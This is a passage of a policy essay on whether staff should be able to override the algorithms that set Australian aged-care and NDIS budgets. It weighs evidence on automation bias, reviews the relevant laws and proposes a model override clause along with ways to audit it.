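The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result. The release also covered only one of the two algorithms, so it may not help a family like Wilson's, whose complaint is about priority.

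Liao reports evidence given at a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Both claims can be true, because the trials tested the questions, and the later assessments informed changes to the algorithm. According to the Ombudsman, the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They are therefore weak evidence about the version that now sets people's funding.

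The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong. Nobody else seems to have settled this either. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to use. It also warns that the tool combines 11 instruments whose errors compound. That worry is reasonable, but independent errors can partly cancel out in a total, so we can't judge the overall error from the number of instruments alone. The Ombudsman's report is good evidence that the system cannot correct its mistakes, but it can't show that the tool makes more of them than assessors would.

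The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing assessment delegates, the officials who make the formal decision, to substitute another result if the tool's is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) describes the version the government announced in July, under which delegates can refer a case to the department when the result does not reflect the person's needs. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

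Referral is better than nothing, and the Older Persons Advocacy Network called the July plan "a sensible approach" while asking for details on appeals. But the delegate has to persuade someone further removed from the older person, who has to wait in the meantime. Waits were already a problem in October 2025, when about 113,150 people were waiting to be assessed and the average wait was 53.5 days.

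Ruston has introduced a bill that goes further than the government's plan. It would let qualified assessors vary a result on clinical grounds and require decision notices to explain how the department used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm's result was wrong would have a right to reassessment. This right is important because a power that applies only to new cases would not help people who already have a bad result. It could also create a large backlog. If the department still carries out 200,000 assessments a year and 5% of the people assessed ask for another, it will have 10,000 extra cases.

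A Senate committee similarly recommended in November 2026 that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee's interim report linked flawed scoring to delays and to early admissions to hospitals and care homes. The Inspector-General of Aged Care had made much the same link in its *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026), but also blamed long waits, higher prices and co-payments. An override would help only with the harm caused by the tool. As Yesil Science points out, it would not repair the scoring, so the department needs to fix the scoring as well as allow overrides.

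### The disability scheme: budgets that staff cannot amend

Under the reported plan for the NDIS, due to start in April 2027, the official who approves a computed budget could reject the assessment behind it but could not change the amount. This is close to the aged-care model.

*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute, provides the clearest analysis of the automation clauses in the August 2026 Act. It examines three provisions of the bill as the government introduced it.

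Proposed section 59B(4) would have let the scheme's chief executive arrange for a computer program to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form a state of mind. No earlier Australian law is known to have said this explicitly. Checking whether an invoice exceeds a price limit needs no judgment, so a computer can do it well, but deciding whether a family can keep caring for someone without coming to harm requires judgment. Section 59C(2) would have let the minister use a legislative instrument, rather than a new Act, to add provisions to the list for automation.

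The bill also allowed the chief executive to substitute a decision for the computer's. The institute asked Parliament to let other officers substitute a correct or preferable decision too, and to delete proposed section 202(2A). Section 202 of the scheme's main Act lets the chief executive delegate powers to staff, so the new subsection was apparently meant to prevent the delegation of this one.

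The bill became Act No. 66 of 2026 after the House of Representatives added the seven-day publication duty. Seven days is far too short to test a system on people with unusual needs. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises the Senate's amendments of 18 August, lists none on automation, so the clauses on discretion and substitution probably survived unchanged. These summaries leave out details, however, so this point needs to be checked against the Act itself.

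If only the chief executive can substitute a decision, the power will be very hard to use. Suppose 6,000 people a year ask for a substitution, a hypothetical figure equal to less than 1% of the scheme's 750,000 participants. Over 250 working days, that is 24 requests a day. A chief executive who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have 20 minutes for each. In practice, staff would prepare the papers for the chief executive to sign, so people whom the law does not name would really be making the decisions. If a proper review takes two hours and an officer can do six hours of casework a day, eight trained officers could handle the same number of requests.

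### The case for limiting overrides

The Australian government has serious reasons for restricting this power. The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funding consistently and equitably, and a formula at least gives two people with the same answers the same result. There is good evidence that human decisions about disability are inconsistent. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) studied applications for US disability insurance, where some examiners approve far more claims than others. It estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the result could depend on which examiner handled the file.

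Overrides may also make decisions less accurate. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared professionals' judgment with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Professionals who depart from a formula usually believe, often wrongly, that the case is special.

Overrides may also favor people who know to ask for them. A retired lawyer whose daughter is a nurse will know that an override exists and will describe her needs in the right terms, while someone with an intellectual disability and no family may simply accept the decision in the letter. The extra hours could go mostly to people who already have the most help, and removing the override would take away one of their advantages.

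A limited budget makes this worse. Suppose a fictional programme can fund 200,000 hours of care a week, or 20 hours each for 10,000 people. If staff raise 15% of the budgets by an average of six hours, they use another 9,000 hours a week, which is the full allowance of 450 other people. The officer sees the person who needs six more hours but never meets the 450 on the waiting list, so kind decisions in individual cases can still produce an unfair result overall.

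### Recorded exceptions and equal treatment

These arguments rule out letting staff pay whatever seems right, but they do not justify having no override, because people who give the same answers may still have different needs. Two women who score 8 out of 20 get the same 14 hours, although one has a stable condition and the other, like the fictional Joan Pike, cannot get out of bed on bad days. Their hours are the same only because the formula does not take bad days into account.

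The research on formulas also fits this problem less well than it first appears to. Researchers could compare the predictions in those studies with something that happened later, such as a diagnosis or a relapse, but no later event shows how many hours of care a person should have had. An agency may find out that someone on 14 hours went to hospital, but it will rarely find out that she stopped leaving the house. The American examiners also decided whole cases themselves. An officer who starts from a computed figure and must give a reason for changing it has much less room to vary, though two officers will still sometimes disagree.

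Written reasons can reduce that disagreement. If an officer restores Joan Pike's 24 hours because her condition fluctuates, the agency can publish the reason without her name, and other officers can apply it to people with the same problem. The agency can also search its files for people with similar conditions who never asked, which deals with the retired lawyer's advantage better than removing the override would. Once a reason has come up ten or twenty times, the agency should change the formula. Something like this eventually happened with motor neurone disease in Australia, but only after public pressure, whereas a record of overrides might have shown the pattern within weeks.

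An agency can measure the remaining inconsistency by sending a sample of cases to two officers who do not see each other's answers. If the officers often disagree, the agency should improve the guidance or the training. It should run the same check on assessors, whose ratings feed the formula. Two assessors can watch the same woman dress, and one may rate her need for help 2 and the other 3. For someone near the edge of a band, the formula turns that small disagreement into a loss of ten hours a week. Removing the override would therefore still leave human inconsistency in the system.

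### Who may override, and on what grounds

The Australian proposals differ on who would have the power to change a result. Ruston's bill would give it to qualified assessors, and the Ombudsman would give it to the delegates who make the formal decision. The government would have delegates refer cases to the department. The assessor knows most about the person, because she has often been in the home and seen obstacles such as stairs. But she may feel pressure from the family, and she sees only her own cases. A delegate is slightly more removed from the family and can compare cases more easily.

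A sensible arrangement would let the assessor put temporary support in place on the day she sees a danger, and have a delegate confirm or change it within a couple of weeks. The delegate should not report to whoever is responsible for keeping the programme within budget. For a medical question, such as whether someone can safely go eight hours without being turned, the delegate also needs advice from a clinician who knows the condition.

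The grounds for changing a result are harder to write. Idaho left "health and safety" undefined, so managers were free to refuse almost anyone. The Ombudsman's phrase "best interests" would give officers no basis for refusing if it were the only ground, because more care is in nearly everybody's interests. "Exceptional circumstances" may be the worst of the three, because the most damaging faults in a formula are common ones. For example, if a tool underestimates the needs of everyone whose condition fluctuates, a person with multiple sclerosis would not qualify as exceptional on that basis.

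Staff should be able to override a result on either of two grounds. The first is that the system left out or misjudged something relevant about the person, such as their bad days or the lack of any relative nearby. The second is that the result would probably cause serious harm, such as an injury, the loss of a job or a move into a nursing home, even if nobody can say exactly where the formula failed. A plain mistake in the inputs needs only a correction and a new calculation, which staff should be able to make without waiting for an override.

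### Before or after, up or down

The grading scale implies that an officer should review the most dangerous cuts before they take effect, and that a quick correction afterwards is enough for minor errors. Reviewing first protects people who already have a service, because they keep it until the officer decides. It doesn't help new applicants, who only wait longer, so they need temporary support during the review.

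Drafters often forget to say whether staff may lower a result as well as raise it. The Senate's amendments to the NDIS law include one power of each kind. The chief executive may use judgment to reduce a plan's funding when a participant has received compensation after the agency worked out the budget. The agency may also increase a plan for someone who needs continuous 24-hour care, if a separate ministerial decision has reduced the funding for some of their supports. The department calls the first power very narrow, and the second covers only people with the highest needs. Both show that the scheme can let people adjust a plan when the government thinks the reason is good enough.

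Wrongly removing hours usually does far more harm than wrongly adding them, so the two kinds of change need different procedures. Brennan and colleagues similarly would generally keep discretion away from computers, except where using it clearly benefits the person. One officer should be able to raise an award quickly. Before lowering one, the officer should tell the person why and give her time to reply. The NDIS amendments already give participants 28 days to respond when the agency claims a debt, and people facing a cut in care should have at least as long.

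A label from a detection system may itself cause harm, so an officer should be able to remove a wrong one easily. The safest rule is that no label enters a file that others can read until a qualified person has confirmed it.

### The record and the money

The record of an override should contain the system's result, the new result, the reason for the change, the evidence and the officer's name. Without the system's original result, nobody can later check whether the system or the officer was closer to the truth. The record also has to be short. If accepting a result takes one click and changing it takes a 40-minute form, staff with a full caseload will mostly accept it, even if they have no tendency to defer to the machine. For the most serious decisions, the agency can make the effort more equal by asking for a reason whether staff accept the result or change it.

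Restoring Joan Pike's ten hours a week at $30 an hour costs $15,600 a year. If this comes out of the local office's budget, her manager has to take it from other clients or explain an overspend, and will probably find reasons to say no. Paying for it from a central reserve removes that pressure. If an agency supports 5,000 people at an average of $30,000 a year, and its officers raise 3% of the budgets by as much as hers, the reserve would need to hold $2.34 million, about 1.6% of the $150 million total. These numbers are invented, but any agency can do the same calculation with the overrides from its trial period.

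If the reserve runs out before the year ends, it would be better for the agency to keep paying for increases where the danger is serious, report the shortfall, and either ask for more money or openly lower the standard bands for everyone. Refusing all further increases would treat people differently depending on whether they fell ill in March or in November. The agency should also agree the override with its funder before launch, to avoid the federal objection that Arkansas met. A funder that rejects pure discretion may still accept a formula with written grounds for exceptions and a fixed reserve.

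### How existing laws divide the work

Most existing laws settle only some of these choices. The table compares four of them.

| Law | What it requires of humans | What a disabled person might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output | Any stated grounds for an override, or a right to ask for one |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A person need not accept a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | Protection when an official has a real but rarely used power to depart from the result |
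| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | Cover for provincial services, since the directive binds federal bodies |
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | A doctor or another qualified clinician decides whether care is medically necessary | Cover for a state agency that sets home-care hours by formula |

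Article 14 comes closest to requiring an override, but it mainly governs how a provider designs the system, so an agency's own policy could still forbid staff to use the override button. Article 26 partly closes this gap by requiring the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. A European agency that copied the Australian aged-care rule would have trouble showing that its assessors had any authority. These duties do not yet apply, and a simple points table may fall outside the Act.

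The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The Austrian job-service system nevertheless escaped the ban, because an Austrian court accepted that advisers had full authority to depart from its result. An official who can only approve a computed budget or order a new assessment has no such authority, so the planned NDIS process would probably count as automated under the GDPR. It could still be lawful, since a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data face stricter conditions.

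Canada's directive links human involvement to the severity and reversibility of the effects, much like the grading scale proposed earlier. Its weakness is the phrase "final decision". A careless agency could claim to have complied when an official signs a budget she cannot change, because she has arguably made the final decision. Drafters who borrow this model should add that the human must be free to reach a different result.

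California's law, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, though software can still approve care by itself. The insurer must also consider the patient's own medical history rather than rely only on data about groups. A related Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to personally review such denials. This one-way design keeps approvals fast and reserves clinicians' time for refusals. It works less well for care hours, where nearly every award is a partial refusal. If a person asks for 30 hours and the formula gives her 24, a strict version would send her case to a clinician, and there might be too many such cases to review properly.

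### A model clause

The clause below keeps the formula as the starting point and is meant to settle each of the choices above. The time limits and the number in paragraph 9 are suggestions that an agency should adjust to its own caseload.

1. This clause applies to any system whose result refuses, cuts, delays or ends a disabled person's service or payment, or sets its amount. Paragraph 10 also applies to systems that detect disability.
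2. The agency must appoint trained officers who can replace the system's result with another. They do not have to rerun the system or alter the person's answers. There must be enough officers to decide every request within ten working days.
3. An officer must replace the result if the system left out or misjudged something relevant about the person and this affected the result, or if the result would probably cause serious harm. Serious harm includes injury, illness, loss of work or schooling, and a move into an institution. The new result must go as far as is needed to put this right, and no further.
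4. An officer may not refuse because the person's problem is common or because money is short.
5. The person, anyone helping her, or any member of staff can ask for an override. An officer can also act without a request.
6. If a result could cause injury, serious illness or a move into an institution, it takes effect only after an officer has examined the case. Until then the person keeps her existing service and owes nothing for it. An assessor can give a new applicant temporary support on the same day.
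7. An officer who wants to lower an award must first tell the person why and give her 28 days to reply.
8. The officer must record the system's result, the new result, the reason, the evidence and the date. Where paragraph 6 applies, the officer must also record a reason for leaving a result unchanged.
9. When officers have given the same reason ten times, the agency must look for other people with the same problem and decide whether to change the system. It must publish that decision without naming anyone.
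10. Nobody may put a detection system's finding in a file that others can use until a qualified person has confirmed it. The person concerned can ask an officer to remove a wrong finding.
11. The agency must pay for increases from a central reserve and not from the budget of the office that asked. If the reserve runs out, the agency must go on paying and report the shortfall to the legislature within 30 days.

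## Checking that staff really use the power

An agency could adopt all eleven paragraphs of that clause and its officers might still approve almost everything the system produces. They may be too busy to open the file, or they may assume the system is more likely to be right than they are. This neglect is harder to detect than a written ban on overrides, because an officer who checks a correct result leaves the same record as one who approves it without checking.

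### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms in ways they often cannot. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. The policies rarely cite evidence that these requirements protect people.

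An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites many experiments in which people accepted an algorithm's incorrect results and overrode correct ones. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode a tool's advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

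His evidence on "meaningful" oversight raises a problem for a rule that also demands interpretability. In some studies, explanations made people trust a tool more even when it was wrong, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. There is still a case for a readable formula, because lawyers and a judge found the faults in Idaho's budget tool. But they had months to look, which a caseworker with a full queue never has. An agency should not count explanations as a safeguard for staff until it has tested whether they help staff catch errors.

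Green's second objection is that a human overseer can make a bad tool look acceptable and then take the blame when it fails. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the software suppliers blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that if a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

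Green's argument only partly fits care budgets. Much of the research is about predictions in which the person has to do better than the software using the same facts. An officer who knows about Joan Pike's bad days has an easier task, because the formula doesn't include them. Green's answer is that people who see a score tend to give more weight to whatever it measures, often without realising it, so the officer may read the neurologist's letter and still think mainly about washing and dressing. Evidence from real offices is the best way to judge how often that happens.

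### Why Polish clerks changed so few results

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to training and other help. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) lists disability among the personal details that affected the score. About a third of people were placed in the lowest group, which could get hardly any support.

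Counsellors could move a person to another group. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Other figures are higher but still below 4%. Nearly half of the counsellors had used the power at least once, so ignorance of it cannot explain the low rate.

The software's design also discouraged counsellors from changing the group it assigned. To make a change, a counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and she saw a warning that the system recorded every change. Accepting the result involved neither. Counsellors were short of time as well. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question.

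According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff told an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their everyday work. Automation bias therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since staff who think a tool is useless are not following it out of trust. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same scheme, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how well staff oversee a system.

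The 0.58% also understates how much the counsellors influenced results, because they decided how to record each answer. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people without an address. Some made sure homeless people ended up in the lowest group whatever their score. An override log would miss much of this, including the harmful part.

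Nobody seems to have established how many of the groupings were wrong, so the number the counsellors should have changed is unknown. GISWatch notes accusations that the scheme discriminated against disabled people, among others. The override rate could not have shown whether these accusations were true.

### Experiments with biased and faulty advice

Experiments can answer the question the Polish data leave open, because the researchers know which advice is bad. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment covered here, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The team worked mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

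Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' own pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which model it came from, and warned those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

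The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the biased one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the biased one led professionals to favour men and discriminate against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Yet even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Although the professionals ignored most of the advice, the rest still pushed them towards discrimination. A manager who saw how often they disagreed with the model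 might have concluded that oversight was working well.

The experiment did not test disability, and the stakes were a few euros, but its follow-up interviews are still useful. Participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Written grounds like those in the model clause would provide some of that guidance.

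An American study from 2025 found much stronger deference. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. Participants mirrored even moderate bias. The underlying paper, *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson and colleagues, reports that people chose the group the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. They chose all groups equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one.

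The gap between 55% and 90% is probably partly due to the applicants. In the American study they were equally qualified, so nothing in the file favored one over another and the recommendation could decide the choice. If that is right, recommendations have the most influence in borderline cases. Joan Pike's was a borderline case, one point below the next band, and these are the cases where an agency most needs its officers to think independently.

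Training alone does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used only written cases, but the bad advice lowered the scores of trained doctors working in their own field.

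Practice may not help much either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They want the EU to make tests of human oversight compulsory. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendations, but their decisions became less accurate. They were least likely to intervene when the recommendation was furthest from the truth. An override added to reassure the public may therefore increase trust in the tool without improving its decisions.

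### Call workers in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20.

For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green accepts that they overrode many of the errors, though he thinks the wider evidence suggests that people generally don't.

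This finding deserves a good deal of weight because it comes from real workers who did not know that anyone would study their decisions. Unlike people in most experiments, they also had the caller's account and other information about the family, so they could notice when a wrong score did not fit the rest of the file. An officer dealing with a care budget is in a similar position if she has time to read the doctor's letters.

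But those errors were glitches, which are easy to notice. If a tool consistently rated disabled parents as more dangerous, its scores would not look odd, especially to a worker already prejudiced against those parents. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was looking into concerns that the county's tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. Critics pointed to its use of data such as mental health treatment records. Parents who rely on public services leave far more of these records than parents who pay for private care. The county replied that parents with disabilities may need additional support.

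These are concerns, not findings, but the county's main defence goes further than the evidence. The county has claimed that the tool has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers are willing to use their own discretion. The 2020 study shows that workers resisted accidentally miscalculated scores, which reveals little about whether they would resist correctly calculated scores with a built-in bias. The county could look for such a bias by comparing how often investigators found that a child had been harmed when disabled and non-disabled parents had the same score. The comparison would be imperfect because investigators may be prejudiced too.

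### Targets and time limits

An employer can formally allow staff to override an algorithm but make that power useless in practice. The Polish ministry did this with little more than a warning and a text box. Two disputes involving US health insurers concern much stronger pressure on staff.

The tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth used it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the tool's prediction, and later within 1%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers apply such a target to the average across a caseload,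 a case manager who gives one patient an extra week has to shorten other patients' stays to meet it.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth the same month. They allege that the company used the tool to override doctors' judgment and that the tool has a 90% error rate. That rate is based on how often patients who appealed a refusal got it reversed. The families themselves say very few patients appeal, so it cannot be the error rate for all decisions. UnitedHealth replied that the tool, nH Predict, is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

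A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this type of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with pressure on staff to shorten stays, but it does not prove that the tool or the target was the cause.

The second dispute is about speed. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the test or treatment was not on an approved list for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

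In its reply, Cigna answers the charge that patients went untreated, though some may have received a bill. It does not explain what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds. On paper, this procedure could satisfy a law that only requires a clinician to make the final decision.

A rule should forbid any target for how often staff agree with a system, and any bonus or penalty linked to the amount of care they approve. It should also limit caseloads. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and an officer has six hours a day for casework, she can review 18 files a day. If her manager gives her 60, the system will in effect decide the other 42.

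### What an override rate hides

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a tool gives the wrong result in 800 of 10,000 cases. Staff change 100 results, 60 of them rightly and 40 wrongly. This removes 60 errors and adds 40, leaving 780. The agency can truthfully report that staff changed 100 decisions, but their review reduced the number of errors by only 20.

Two other offices with the same tool and the same override rate could do much better or worse:

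| Office | Right changes | Wrong changes | Override rate | Errors left | Share of the tool's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 1% | 780 | 7.5% |
| B | 95 | 5 | 1% | 710 | 11.9% |
| C | 30 | 70 | 1% | 840 | 3.8% |

Office C would do less harm if its staff never overrode the algorithm. Yet a regulator who looked only at the override rate would treat all three offices alike, and one who demanded more overrides might make Office C worse. The risk is real because Green found official guidance warning that decisions may count as solely automated if humans agree with the system too often.

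The table also shows that staff in Office A are good at spotting errors. They found 60 in 100 cases, whereas 100 cases picked at random would contain only about eight. But they examine or change too few cases to make much difference, since even 100 perfect corrections would leave 700 errors. Extra time would probably help this office more than extra training, while Office C needs to find out why its staff are usually wrong.

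Counting errors doesn't show how serious each one is. If the 60 right changes restored night care and the 40 wrong ones added a few unnecessary hours, Office A did far more good than a net gain of 20 suggests. A few changes can also have a large effect on one group. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) showed on a standard dataset that overseers can significantly alter a system's overall effects even when they are allowed to change only a limited number of results. If all 40 wrong changes in Office A removed support from people in a group of 400 with psychosocial disabilities, one in ten of that group would have lost support because of human oversight.

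### Better ways to check

To fill in a table like that one, an agency has to know which results were wrong. The most useful way to find out is a blind second decision. Each month, another officer decides a random sample of files without seeing the system's result or the first officer's decision, and someone who knows about the disability involved settles any disagreement.

In Office A, staff accepted 9,900 results, of which 740 were wrong. A random sample of 400 accepted results would contain about 30 errors, or 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5% to 11%. The agency could then estimate that its staff had missed between 500 and 1,000 errors, which it could not learn from an override log. It would also owe corrections to the roughly 30 people whose wrong results appeared in the sample.

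Blind decisions can also show how much the system's figure influences staff. Suppose officers who see a result of 14 hours approve it 97% of the time, while officers who have not seen it choose 14 for the same files only 70% of the time. Some of that gap may be harmless, since a shared starting point makes decisions more consistent. But if the blind officers usually choose more hours, the system is probably leading staff to approve less support than they would otherwise have given.

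The agency can check whether staff are paying attention by planting test cases in their normal queue. It takes old files whose right answer it knows and attaches a wrong result to them. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff see. The agency should plant correct results too, because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It must make sure no test decision reaches a real person, and it should tell staff in advance that such cases exist.

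If staff catch 12 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 24%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 37%. One round of tests is therefore a poor basis for judging an office, and even less reliable for judging an individual. Test cases also contain only the faults their writers thought of, so disabled people should help write them.

Time per case is easier to measure, because the software can record when an officer opens a file, which documents she looks at and when she decides. An officer who decides a 30-page case in 40 seconds cannot have read it, although one who takes longer may still be careless. The agency should publish the median time and the share of decisions made in less than a plausible minimum, since a few very long cases can raise the average and hide rushed decisions. If managers use the times to rank staff, people will leave files open while they do other things.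 Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, suggest that management could promise not to use such data in performance reviews.

The agency should break all of these results down by disability group, and by whether the person had a lawyer or relative to help. Equal override rates can be a bad sign if the tool makes more errors for some groups than others. Suppose the tool is wrong for 6% of people overall and 30% of deafblind people, and staff change 1% of results both overall and for deafblind people. Staff are then correcting at most one in six errors overall, but at most one in thirty for deafblind people.

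### Software that checks the human

All these checks treat the human as a safeguard against the software, but software can also guard against human error, as the US Social Security Administration has shown in its disability programme. About 1,500 judges there hear appeals from people refused disability benefits, and their decisions have long varied for reasons that have little to do with the applicant. When the agency studied their mistakes, it found that nearly all were inadvertent. Busy staff had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, worked.

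Its tool, Insight, checks a decision for about 30 possible quality problems. Software extracts the findings and reasons from the text and combines them with data the agency holds. Rules and machine-learning models then look for inconsistencies. For example, if a draft relies on a regulation for a particular age group, Insight can compare it with the applicant's date of birth. The writer sees an alert and decides what to do. Appeals staff have had the tool since late 2017 and hearing offices since late 2018.

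The order of work avoids much of the problem with automation bias because a human reaches a view first, and the software then flags possible mistakes without proposing a result. In another project, the agency built a model to estimate which cases were likely to succeed and used it to move those cases up the queue, but took care to hide the estimates from the people deciding the cases.

Glaze and colleagues report that internal studies linked Insight to better work and faster processing, but that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Some of them worked on the agency's systems, so their favourable account needs independent confirmation. Insight mainly checks whether a decision follows policy. It can detect that a judge skipped a required step, but probably not that the judge wrongly disbelieved an honest applicant.

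Working in the same order could improve overrides. Green mentions evidence that people make better use of an algorithm if they record a preliminary decision before they see its suggestion. An officer could read Joan Pike's file and write down 22 hours before the screen showed 14. She would then have to explain the difference instead of just approving a number. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions that could cause serious harm. For other decisions, if an officer is about to approve a cut without having opened a recent hospital letter in the file, the software could warn her.

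### Proof before adoption

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies by requiring them to answer two questions in a published report before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. The first is whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would leave a decision entirely to humans if it needs a lot of individual judgment and the algorithm is not trustworthy. If the algorithm is trustworthy but the decision still needs a lot of judgment, he would keep humans in charge unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

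The second question is whether people can really oversee the tool. The agency would test this in experiments, first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. It would also need a plan to monitor the staff after the launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the tool. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

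But elected bodies also set the budgets. A council that wants to save money may approve a harsh tool, and disabled people are a minority of its voters, so public approval cannot replace individual rights. Green's plan could also favour the existing process, which has usually not passed any test and may be just as inaccurate. An agency should run the same blind checks on its human decisions to make the comparison fair.

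The requirement for evidence is the most valuable part of the proposal, and it need not cost much. Officers can review the system's results during the parallel run before launch. The agency can count how many planted errors they catch, compare their decisions with ones made without seeing the system's results, and track how both measures change when the queue gets longer. Tests under a normal workload are essential, because an officer who catches most errors with an hour for each file may catch almost none with five minutes.

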